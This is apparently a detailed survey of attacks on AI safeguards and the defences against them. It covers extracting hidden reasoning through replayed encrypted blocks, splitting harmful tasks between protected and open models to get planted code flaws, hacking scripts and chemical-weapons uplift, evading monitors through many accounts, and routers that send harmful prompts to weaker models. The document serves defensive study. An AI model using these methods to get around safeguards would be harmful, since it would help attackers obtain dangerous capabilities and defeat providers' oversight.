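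The formula gives no link for block 1, which has no predecessor, so the table assumes a fixed starting value. When the customer sends a fourth message, the server decrypts the blocks in the order they arrive, recalculates each link and compares it with the one in the block. In ordinary use they all match. Replays turn out differently:

| What arrives | Account | Session | Previous block | Decision |
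|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 alone, from account B | Wrong | Wrong | Missing | Reject |
| Block 2 alone, from account A in a new session | Right | Wrong | Missing | Reject |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in order, from account A in session S, addressed to Haiku 4.5 | Right | Right | Right | Accept |

The last request looks identical to one from a customer who has finished the hard part of the job and wants a cheaper model for the rest. The proposal deliberately allows it, and its links contain no reference to a model.

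Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that chaining can't stop an attacker from replaying a whole conversation in order. They argue that it still makes extraction harder, because the attacker needs the full session instead of a single block, and that this is enough to defeat extraction at scale. That seems too optimistic for distillation, because someone collecting training data can ask one question per conversation. The full session is then a question, an answer and one block, all of which the attacker already has. Chaining is more useful against splicing, where an attacker moves a block from one conversation into another.

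The formula also leaves out the customer's messages. The paper says the chain binds each user turn, but only the reasoning goes into the hash, so a client could keep the blocks in order and rewrite everything between them. Elsewhere, the paper suggests also hashing the exact prompt and the preceding history. That would catch the rewriting but bring back the problem with compaction.

### What happens when a conversation gets shorter

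The appendix lists four properties that a chained scheme could have:

- P1, ordinality: if block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first.
- P2, full integrity: each block follows exactly the block that originally preceded it, with none missing.
- P3, leak monitoring: the provider keeps comparing published text with any decoded reasoning that turns up in support requests or abuse reports.
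- P4, non-replayability: the server never accepts the same block twice.

P4 is hard to reconcile with the interface it is meant for. A client resends the entire conversation with every message, so the server receives block 1 repeatedly in ordinary use. A server that took P4 literally would accept block 1 with the customer's second message and reject it with the third. It would also have to remember every block it had accepted, which the stateless design avoids. A provider could work around this by reissuing all the blocks with each reply, but the paper does not suggest it.

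P2 conflicts with compaction. If the payroll customer's software drops block 2 to save space, the server can no longer recalculate the link in block 3, which depends on R2. It would have to issue new links for block 3 and, in a longer session, for every block after it. The researchers settle for P1 in general and P2 only for stretches of conversation that remain intact.

To check a shortened conversation they recommend a *Merkle tree*, a way of summarising many items in one hash. In the payroll session, the server hashes the three blocks to get h1, h2 and h3, and then combines them:

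h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

root = H(h12 ‖ h3)

The provider keeps only the root. Later the client deletes blocks 1 and 2 and sends block 3 together with h12. The server hashes block 3, joins the result to h12, hashes again and gets the root. This shows that block 3 belongs to this session and followed the two deleted blocks, without the server needing either of them. Checking one block in a session of 1,000 takes only about ten extra hashes. But the provider has to store a root for each session, so the interface is no longer entirely stateless.

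A fork inherits the chain up to the point where it splits off, then continues independently. The researchers treat a switch to a cheaper model as another fork, which is why the third replay in the example succeeds.

### Blocks that already exist

A new format can't protect blocks already written in the old one. The remedy for those is still to retire the old keys (*key rotation*), even though customers then lose the reasoning in their own stored sessions. The server can recognise old blocks by the key identifier in their headers, so key rotation works whether or not the provider adopts the new bindings.

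For companies that keep large archives of paused work, the paper suggests a limited period in which the server accepts both formats, and a service that reissues old blocks in the new format once the provider has confirmed that the customer owned the original session. But during that period the server would also accept old blocks copied from public logs. The reissuing service would need some other record to confirm ownership, because an old block doesn't record its owner, and the provider may not have such a record for customers who asked it to retain nothing.

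### Simpler alternatives

A provider could avoid portable blocks by storing the reasoning on its own servers and giving the client a random identifier. Panfilov and colleagues write that this rules out replay and extraction. The attacker no longer has the encrypted text, but if a customer can continue a stored conversation with a cheaper model, and the provider loads the old reasoning into that model, the customer can still ask for a copy. The provider therefore still has to check who owns the identifier and restrict which models may load each trace.

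Another option is to reject any block that a different model version wrote. This would have stopped Haiku 4.5 from reading Opus 4.8's reasoning, and it is much easier to build than a hash chain. But customers would lose the reasoning whenever they changed models, and a block could still move between two accounts using the same model.

A provider could also discard the reasoning after each reply, and Alibaba's Qwen models have a setting for this. A partial version was common on Claude, where the API automatically ignored thinking blocks from previous turns, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. The API still used blocks from the turn in progress, where a model needs its reasoning between tool calls. In July 2026 the Claude 4.5 models, including Haiku, accepted a replayed block at that point in the turn. Deleting all the reasoning would leave nothing to replay, but the model would have to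 redo its reasoning after each step.

### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic combined several of these ideas. Its models now differ in whose blocks they can read, and Anthropic's developer documentation gives these rules for the models up to Fable 5 and Mythos 5:

| Model | Whose blocks it can read |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Only those of the models in this row |
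| Opus 5 | Its own, and those of the models in the first row |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Each other's, those of Mythos Preview and Opus 5, and those of the models in the first row |

Reasoning mostly passes from weaker models to stronger ones in this group. Among the newer models, Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks.

But the compatibility rules still let Haiku 4.5 read blocks from Opus 4.8, and the best-known demonstration of the attack used these two models. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out that attack by August, so something other than the rules must have stopped it. The rules also let every Claude model read blocks from the older group, so the rules alone would not keep a thought planted with Haiku 4.5 out of a stronger model's session.

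When a model can't read a block, the API leaves it out of that request and the model answers without it. The API returns no error and doesn't charge for the omitted text. The block stays in the client's copy of the conversation, so the first model can use its earlier reasoning again if the customer switches back. This is less disruptive than the outright rejection that Panfilov and colleagues describe, because the customer can continue the conversation after switching models, with some reasoning temporarily unavailable.

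The rules are stricter after a refusal. When the API passes a refused request to a permitted fallback model, the fallback can never read the refusing model's reasoning. This seems wise because that reasoning may cover the material the model declined to provide.

The two other checks depend on the model and, for one of them, on the age of the account. Anthropic's help article on preserved thinking sets out who gets which:

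| Model that wrote the block | Works only in the account that produced it, or a linked one | Context check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | All API accounts |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | No | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 |

An "account" is an organisation on Anthropic's API and an AWS account on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so colleagues can continue each other's sessions with the reasoning intact. If someone continues a session in an unlinked account, the API silently drops the reasoning block.

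Anthropic says it checks the account so that a leaked transcript doesn't expose the reasoning inside it, and so that distillers can't use new accounts to continue their harvested transcripts after Anthropic bans their old ones. For some models, the API can also omit blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing, which is close to the revocation that Panfilov and colleagues recommend.

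However, one account can serve several customers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory that Chinese companies engaged in distillation send requests through aggregators that hide who the user is. If an aggregator makes all its calls from one account, an account check treats all its customers as one.

### The context check and its costs

The context check is much stricter than the proposed hash chain. It covers the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message, and a block fails if any of these has changed since the model wrote the block. The API then returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the failing blocks.

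Anthropic says distillers commonly got Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the text before a block. The check therefore also protects a model's reasoning from attacks that don't involve a cheaper model.

Legitimate software also edits earlier text, for example when it shortens old messages, inserts reminders, or adds a tool halfway through a job. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, advises them to make their software append-only, so that it adds to a conversation without rewriting it. It says simple compaction always passes the check, because the software sends only a summary and a new message, with no old blocks to check. The check can fail when the software summarises the older part of a conversation but keeps the latest exchanges word for word, because the blocks in those exchanges originally followed the full text and now follow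 a summary.

Anthropic responds by doing the compaction itself. One beta feature summarises older turns while keeping recent ones intact, and another changes the tools without editing anything earlier. Panfilov and colleagues tried to design a binding loose enough to still work after other people's compaction. Anthropic chose a tight binding and is asking developers to change their software. A tight binding is easier to enforce, but it makes customers more dependent on the provider's own tools.

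Anthropic warns that dropping the reasoning blocks instead can significantly increase the number of tokens a model produces, and recommends doing so only as a stopgap.

This burden probably explains why the check doesn't yet cover every account. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. An attacker with an account from before 31 August can still edit the context around blocks from Opus 5.5, for example. Anthropic does apply the check to all accounts on its newest and strongest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

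According to the developer documentation, a developer who removes a password from the history should also remove every thinking block after the password first appears, because any of those blocks may repeat it.

### How well Anthropic's defences work

In October, Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same estimate as reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This is a wide range, since distillers who used to extract a million tokens would now get between 10,000 and 100,000. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figures would exclude distillers whose methods it has not noticed.

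The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of binding, because Anthropic also introduced other defences. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report that covers both companies, these included a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic put the rate of wrongly stopped requests below 0.1%, but a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could still have up to 1,000 stopped. Anthropic charges for the requests it stops, and listed this among the drawbacks.

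### What OpenAI and Google changed

The replay campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September gave it a more urgent reason to act than a research paper did. According to 日本時事新聞, the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had a model write it out in readable form. On 24 and 25 July alone, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts, though OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. Distillers were therefore already replaying blocks in the month when Panfilov and colleagues tested the method.

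GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, ties reasoning to the conversation history that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards all later reasoning. OpenAI also prevents its older, less protected model series from reading the reasoning of newer models.

OpenAI's API change affects ordinary developers in much the same way as Anthropic's. OpenAI flags the change in its guide to the model, as Southern (2026) notes in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Software that replaces old messages with a summary, trims tool results or changes settings midway through a conversation will lose the later reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. Like Anthropic, OpenAI recommends append-only conversations. It also supplies its own compaction, which preserves the reasoning that follows.

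OpenAI has added several safeguards around these bindings. It trains its models on past successful attacks so that they refuse similar requests but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers also check inputs and outputs. O'Shei describes the output check as including the arguments of tool calls, which are the values a model passes to an outside program. If the check didn't include these, a model could give a harmless answer and still put its reasoning into a search query, for example.

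OpenAI tested the result with six AI attackers, which adjusted their methods to the target's responses and had only the information an outside user would have:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would succeed about 8,640 times against the older defences and about 32 times against the newer ones. Both the model and the defences changed, so the comparison can't show how much the history binding contributed. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the new filters block legitimate requests, so this drawback can't be compared with Anthropic's.

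GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a month after Panfilov and colleagues found that their attack no longer worked on any provider. Their failed attempts showed that the providers had stopped one known method, but OpenAI's attackers could try others, and they got through 54.0% of the time against the new model. A repair of this kind needs testing against attackers who adapt to it, and OpenAI now recommends that other developers keep records of successful attacks and rerun them whenever the defences change.

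Google acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attack then stopped working on its models as well. Panfilov and colleagues do not say what Google changed, so the fix could be a binding, a filter or additional training.

### The model that continues must still read

Even with a perfect binding, whichever model continues a conversation must receive the earlier reasoning in readable form, and the customer can ask it to copy that reasoning out. The context check can't prevent this because it covers only what came before a block, and customers must be free to add new messages after it.

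At that point, protection depends on the model's refusal and on the classifiers. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also recommend training models to refuse to transcribe their reasoning, even when the block is valid and in its proper place, but they regard this as work still to be done. OpenAI's 0.9% figure for reasoning behind the current question suggests that a well-defended model can block nearly all such requests, but not all. The researchers advise users not to rely on encrypted blocks to keep information confidential, however the provider encrypts them.

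Binding is still useful because it limits which models an attacker can use to read a block. In July, an attacker could use Haiku 4.5 with one fixed request. If only Fable 5.2 and models with similar safeguards can read a Fable 5.2 block, the attacker has to get past those safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring of its strongest models.

### Should the reasoning be secret at all?

These protections exist because providers hide the reasoning from customers, who could otherwise read it without tricking a model into copying it out.

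The best evidence for hiding reasoning comes from OpenAI's experiment with student models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, a student trained on full reasoning traces and with a little reinforcement learning scored 36.0%, while a student trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On a second security test, SEC-bench Pro, the scores at that budget were 38.4% and 30.6%. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%. Full traces therefore seem to pass on dangerous skills that summaries do not, but mainly to students with large reasoning budgets.

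Hiding the reasoning also lets a model think about a harmful subject without showing the user what it thought. Panfilov and colleagues count this as a benefit, but they weigh it against two harms that exist only because users can't read the blocks: planted instructions that nobody can see and private data that nobody can remove.

Leaving commercial motives aside, they favor letting customers read the reasoning. A provider has few safety researchers but many customers who see the models doing real work, so readable reasoning would let far more people notice when something goes wrong. O'Shei adds that seeing the reasoning can let people stop an agent before it does something destructive, rather than clean up afterwards.

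Neither side has made the most important comparison, between how often customers would catch a failure by reading the reasoning and how much harm copied models would do. Openness might also make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing, because a provider has a reason to train it to look presentable once customers can read it. The researchers' suggestion of opening up only older models avoids part of the problem, because a rival gains less from copying them, but failures in those models also matter least to customers using the latest ones.

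At a minimum, Panfilov and colleagues want providers to tell users when personal information enters the hidden reasoning and to state exactly which cryptographic guarantees protect it. Anthropic now documents which models and accounts can open a block, and warns that blocks can contain private information. But a customer still can't check whether a particular block contains a password, and Anthropic advises deleting the block.

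## Protected and unprotected models used together on one task

Binding can stop a cheaper model from opening a protected model's reasoning, but it doesn't protect the answers, which the customer receives as ordinary text. The customer can paste them into any other model, including one from another company or one running on the customer's own computer. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models used this way can produce harmful material that neither would reliably produce alone. They ran their experiments in April and May 2024 on models that are now well out of date.

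### Two ways to divide the work

Many harmful tasks combine a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A protected model will do the hard part because it contains nothing to refuse, and a less protected model can then do the easy part. The attacker doesn't have to trick the protected model or get past its safeguards.

Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it can't do the task by itself, which is roughly how developers test models before release. The protected model is safe in this sense because it refuses, and the less protected model because it isn't capable enough.

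In manual decomposition, a person decides how to divide the task. To get a program with a deliberate security flaw, for example, the attacker has the protected model write a secure program and the less protected model add the flaw. For some tasks, it isn't obvious how to divide the work, so the researchers also tested automated decomposition. The less protected model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the protected model solves them, and the less protected model uses the solutions as worked examples when it attempts the original task.

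The protected models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The less protected models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The table gives success rates for some pairs, with Claude 3 Opus as the protected model for text and code.

| Task | Less protected model | That model alone | That model doing every part | Protected model alone | Both together |
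|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Tweets to turn one reader against a politician | Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
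| Tweets that must work on two readers | Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

To test whether dividing a task helps by itself, the researchers had each less protected model do every part. This made almost no difference for Llama 2 70B, so its jump to 42.7% came from the code that Opus wrote. But dividing the task accounts for most of the improvement in the tweets aimed at one reader, where Mistral 7B reached 68.0% without Opus. Opus contributed more to the harder task, in which the tweets had to work on two readers at once.

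Mistral 7B alone could plant a flaw in about a quarter of the programs, so it was hardly safe for that task, and pairing it with a protected model made the problem worse.

Refusal training on the less protected model made a difference. Llama 2 13B refused more than 80% of the time even when given finished code from Claude, and its pairing with Opus succeeded only 4.0% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 7B refused about half the time, and its pairing succeeded 10.0% of the time. However, someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed models.

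Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, which some of the researchers found hard to judge without a language model's help. GPT-4 also simulated the readers of the tweets, which makes the tweet result the weakest. For the code, the rise from about 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain, particularly since nobody was trying to cause such errors. The researchers made little effort to *jailbreak* the protected models (find wording that gets past their refusals), so an attacker might have done better on some tasks with the protected model alone.

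### Results on later models

Developers have since made their models much better at refusing, which makes this method relatively more useful to an attacker. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that protected models usually refuse and small open models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. When a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into harmless-looking ones for GPT-5 and worked out the answer from GPT-5's replies, the pair got 50.6% right.

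Some of those correct answers will have been guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. The gain was also smaller on models with weaker safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better than dividing the questions.

In a test on harmless questions that a strong model would answer anyway, dividing the questions lowered accuracy. Dividing a question therefore helps only by getting answers out of a model that would otherwise refuse.

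*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the less protected model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, directed several copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy saw only a narrow piece of a hacking exercise. On a difficult set of exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with their help.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 491 invented cybersecurity programming tasks. Two commercial models refused all of them when asked directly. An open model with its refusals removed then divided each task and sent the pieces separately to a protected service, with one try per piece. For 262 tasks, the open model failed alone but the combined answers worked. The tasks ran only in a sandbox, and all the code had to pass automatic tests, which are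 better evidence than a language model's opinion of the code.

### Training an open model on harmless answers

In all these experiments, the attacker needs the protected model each time. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a method that needs it only once, to produce training data. Unlike the distillation of hidden reasoning, this method uses only answers that the protected model gives openly. The attacker can then use the resulting, more capable open model without contacting the provider again.

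The researchers chose chemical weapons as their subject because Anthropic had already built safeguards and tests for it. The method has three steps:

1. Write questions in a harmless field close to the harmful one. The researchers asked how to make about 5,000 well-known organic chemicals, after removing any that seemed useful for weapons.
2. Collect the protected model's answers, in most experiments those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
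3. *Fine-tune* an open model on the questions and answers, which means training it further on them. The researchers started from versions that other people had altered so that they never refused.

They then gave the open model eight tasks about chemical weapons and measured how far it had moved towards Claude's level:

performance gap recovered = (F − W) ÷ (S − W)

W is the open model's score before the training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If these were 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0, the open model would have recovered 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gap, or 40%.

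Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap on average, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. To test whether Claude's answers caused the improvement, the researchers also trained the same models on chemistry textbooks and on the models' own answers. Neither helped much, and in some cases the models got worse.

In a separate comparison, the share of the gap recovered depended heavily on the subject of the questions: 33.7% for making organic chemicals, 16.9% for biology and 11.2% for inorganic chemistry. Llama therefore wasn't just copying Claude's confident style, which would have been much the same in every subject.

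Safeguards that restricted an attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the benefit of training on Claude's answers. Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap when the researchers trained it on openly harmful answers, compared with 33.7% for harmless ones. But a better teacher more than made up for this, as the same Llama model recovered 71.1% with harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus. That figure still measures progress towards the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't mean that Llama came close to Opus.

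Results improved with each new release in both the Anthropic and OpenAI families tested. The models now on sale are several generations newer and would be even better teachers if the trend has continued, though today's open models also start from a higher level and have less to gain.

The danger these percentages represent is hard to judge. The researchers first scored answers by counting technical keywords, but this caught only 10.5% of the mistakes they had planted. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each answer with reference answers, step by step. This caught about half of the planted mistakes and agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 88% of the time. In chemistry, one wrong solvent can ruin a whole procedure, so a judge that misses half of such mistakes may rate a useless answer highly. Nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory, and recovering 40% of the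 gap in scores does not mean someone has made 40% of the progress needed to build a weapon.

### Whether this counts as an access-control failure

In the earlier cases, someone obtained data that the system should have kept from them. Haiku 4.5 copied out reasoning that Anthropic had hidden, and Mollema's token gave access to other organisations' directories. Here the customer asks an ordinary question and gets an answer that the provider allows. The harmful content isn't in that answer, so the less protected model has to add it.

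Here the models share plain text, which anyone can read if the customer shows it to them. No check is missing, because the provider has checked each request and correctly allowed it. There is also no token to bind to an account and no key to retire. On a strict definition this isn't an access-control failure, and a provider that had repaired every other failure described so far would still be exposed to it.

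Better judgement by the model wouldn't solve the problem either. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is part of something harmful, because the attacker decides how much context the model sees. Glukhov, Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025) about questions that can serve both good and bad purposes, and argue that making a model robust against hostile prompts can't be enough.

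Sun and colleagues prove this. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one person who will join the pieces together. If everything the provider can see is identical in both cases, any rule it follows must treat them identically. Reading the answers as well as the questions, or using a more capable model, doesn't help, because the answers would be identical too. To tell the cases apart, the provider needs to know something about who will receive the answers.

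Still, the failure has the same origin as the others: developers decided how much protection each model needed by considering it alone, but the harm comes from what the models can do together. Jones and colleagues want developers to treat safety as a property of all the available models rather than of each one. A provider could then make rules about what a customer collects over time. This would be a form of access control, but much harder to enforce than a check on a single request.

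### Watching one account

The simplest such rule looks at everything one customer has asked. Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark, scoring each detector on how well it ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the divided questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack.

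They then kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, read them together. Its score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push suspicious prompts off a list of recent ones by asking many harmless questions. But even when the list kept the most suspicious prompts, enough harmless questions caused many more false alarms.

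This method assumes that the provider can connect all of an attacker's requests. Anthropic has accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that a well-funded attacker can keep its requests from being connected.

### Watching many accounts

A provider can also look for related requests from different accounts. Brown and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar conversations as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious ones, a language model reads them together. The monitor added almost no delay to around 99% of requests.

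With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that interrupted the same share caught 55%. The advantage was larger with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. A real provider probably has a far smaller proportion of harmful traffic than either test. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

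In 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets, with a separate program dividing the work into small, innocent-looking jobs. Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from different sessions, but only after it had begun.

Sun and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They took 91 of the tasks that worked when divided and added 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested ten defences, one adapted from the 2026 monitor. On kinds of task new to the defences, every one that stayed within these limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

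The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version with one attempt, where the defender can't tell attackers' requests from harmless ones. The lowest success rate to which any defence can hold the attacker is:

attack success = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the number of harmless requests that the defence wrongly blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The 91 tasks need 365 pieces of code. Suppose a different harmless user asks for each piece. To stop a task, the defence must block one of its pieces, which also blocks one harmless request, so D is 91, or about 25% of the harmless requests. A provider willing to block only 1% of harmless requests could block 3.65 on average, and 96% of attacks would succeed.

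The two studies disagree partly because they used different harmless traffic. The 2026 monitoring study used ordinary coding and web tasks, so an attack stood out a little. Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless users who wanted exactly the same code as the attacker. Real traffic must lie between the two, and it probably varies by subject, because many more people want help reading a log file than want help with an unusual chemical process. Nobody outside the providers has the data to measure this.

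Sun and colleagues find that accounts can help. If ordinary users keep returning under recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, an ideal defence could stop every attack on the first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. But with the blocking rate held at 1%, the attacker's success rate rises to 37% with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen. The service would therefore have to make new accounts and repeated attempts harder or more expensive, for example through identity checks, payment or limits on use. These measures also make the service less private or less convenient for everyone else.

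### Sharing signals between companies

An attacker can spread requests over several providers as well as several accounts. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect attempts to copy their models. The article relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures on how many attempts the sharing has caught. Because the sharing is meant to stop distillation, it may not help against an attacker who needs only four pieces of code, though one collecting thousands of chemistry answers to train a model might look much like a distiller.

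Even perfect sharing would reveal only half of the work. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker can run an open-weight model privately, so a provider can see only the harmless requests. They suggest looking for the finished product instead. For example, GitHub, where programmers publish code, could scan for planted flaws. Such scans would miss a script that the attacker runs without publishing it.

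### Judging a release by what it adds

Developers could also change how they test a model before release. Instead of asking only whether the new model will carry out a harmful task, they could ask how much it helps someone who already has the open models. Brown and colleagues call this *misuse uplift* in their 2025 benchmark:

misuse uplift = success rate with the protected model's help − success rate of the unprotected model alone

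For the 2024 code experiment, the formula puts the uplift from Claude 3 Opus at 40.7 percentage points for someone with Llama 2 70B (42.7 − 2.0) and 25.4 points for someone with Mistral 7B (49.7 − 24.3). The pair with Mistral succeeded more often, but less of its success is attributable to Opus.

The experiments show that developers can measure this, and that the result differs from one release to the next. Measuring it would pick up the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus as teachers, which a test of refusals would miss. Developers would need to repeat the measurement whenever a new open model is released, because that model could be paired with every protected model already on sale. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides a benchmark of divided tasks for AI agents, which makes repeated testing easier.

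As open models improve, they can do more alone, so each new protected model adds less to what people can do. A developer could report a low uplift for a model that was helping people do very dangerous things, because they could have done the same with open models alone. Measuring uplift may be the right way to assign responsibility to one company, but it doesn't limit the total danger.

A developer that finds a high uplift also has no easy remedy. Most of the useful training data came from one narrow field, but restricting that field did not stop the attack when Kaunismaa and colleagues tested it. They used a version of Claude with strict filters for chemical weapons, which refused 99.92% of their ordinary chemistry questions, including one about the safest chemical to make. They then asked about less obviously related subjects and collected 4,035 usable answers. Llama recovered 49.0% of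 the gap with these, about as much as with answers from an unfiltered Claude model. The filters also made Claude nearly useless to a chemistry student. The researchers suggest giving detailed scientific help only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Students could then get help again, but every such customer would have to apply.

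## Routers that choose which model answers

In those experiments, the attacker decided which model did which part of the work. Many products leave that choice to a *router*, a small program behind a single interface that reads each request and sends it to a cheaper or a stronger model. Companies use routers to save money. But if the models have different safeguards, the router's choice also affects security, because it determines which safeguards apply to each request.

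Routers drew wide attention in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. A router chose between several models, some weaker and cheaper than others (Fortune, 2025), though many users assumed GPT-5 was a single new model.

### How a router decides

A typical router estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer than the weak one, and compares it with a threshold, α:

P(strong model answers better) ≥ α: use the strong model

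P(strong model answers better) < α: use the weak model

Suppose α is 0.3. A question about the capital of France might score 0.1 and go to the weak model, while a request for a difficult proof might score 0.6 and go to the strong one. Raising α sends more requests to the weak model and lowers the cost.

Much of the research uses four routers from the open-source project RouteLLM, trained mainly on people's votes about which of two models answered a question better. One router looks up similar past questions. Another uses matrix factorisation, which learns a set of numbers for each model and each question and combines them into a score. The third is a small classifier built on the language model BERT, and the fourth is a version of Llama 3 8B that predicts how good the weak model's answer would be. All four estimate answer quality, not whether a request is dangerous or whether the weak model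 would refuse it.

Cloudflare's Auto Router, which entered public beta in October 2026, scores what is at stake in a request as well as its difficulty, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Practitioners have questioned how well it tracks the stakes during a long agent session, where a single message may look trivial. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026) still describes the company's router mainly in terms of cost and quality.

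### How routing changes the failure rate

Suppose a chatbot has two models behind it. The protected model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the less protected model with 20%. If the router sends 80% of harmful requests to the less protected model, the product's failure rate is:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16% + 0.2% = 16.2%

A company that tested only the protected model would expect a 1% failure rate. Improving that model would barely help, because even if it never failed, the product would still fail 16% of the time. Halving the less protected model's failure rate would bring the total down to 8.2%. For a total of 2% with both models unchanged, the router could send at most about 5% of harmful requests to the less protected one.

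The 16.2% is an average for people who accept whichever model they get. Someone who can steer every request to the less protected model will succeed 20% of the time. Steering matters most in products that choose the model for the user, because customers who can pick the less protected model by name don't need to steer.

### Where routers send harmful requests

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave 50 harmful prompts to three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service.

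| Router | Strong model | Weak model | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 4% |
| BERT | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 8% |
| Llama-based | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |

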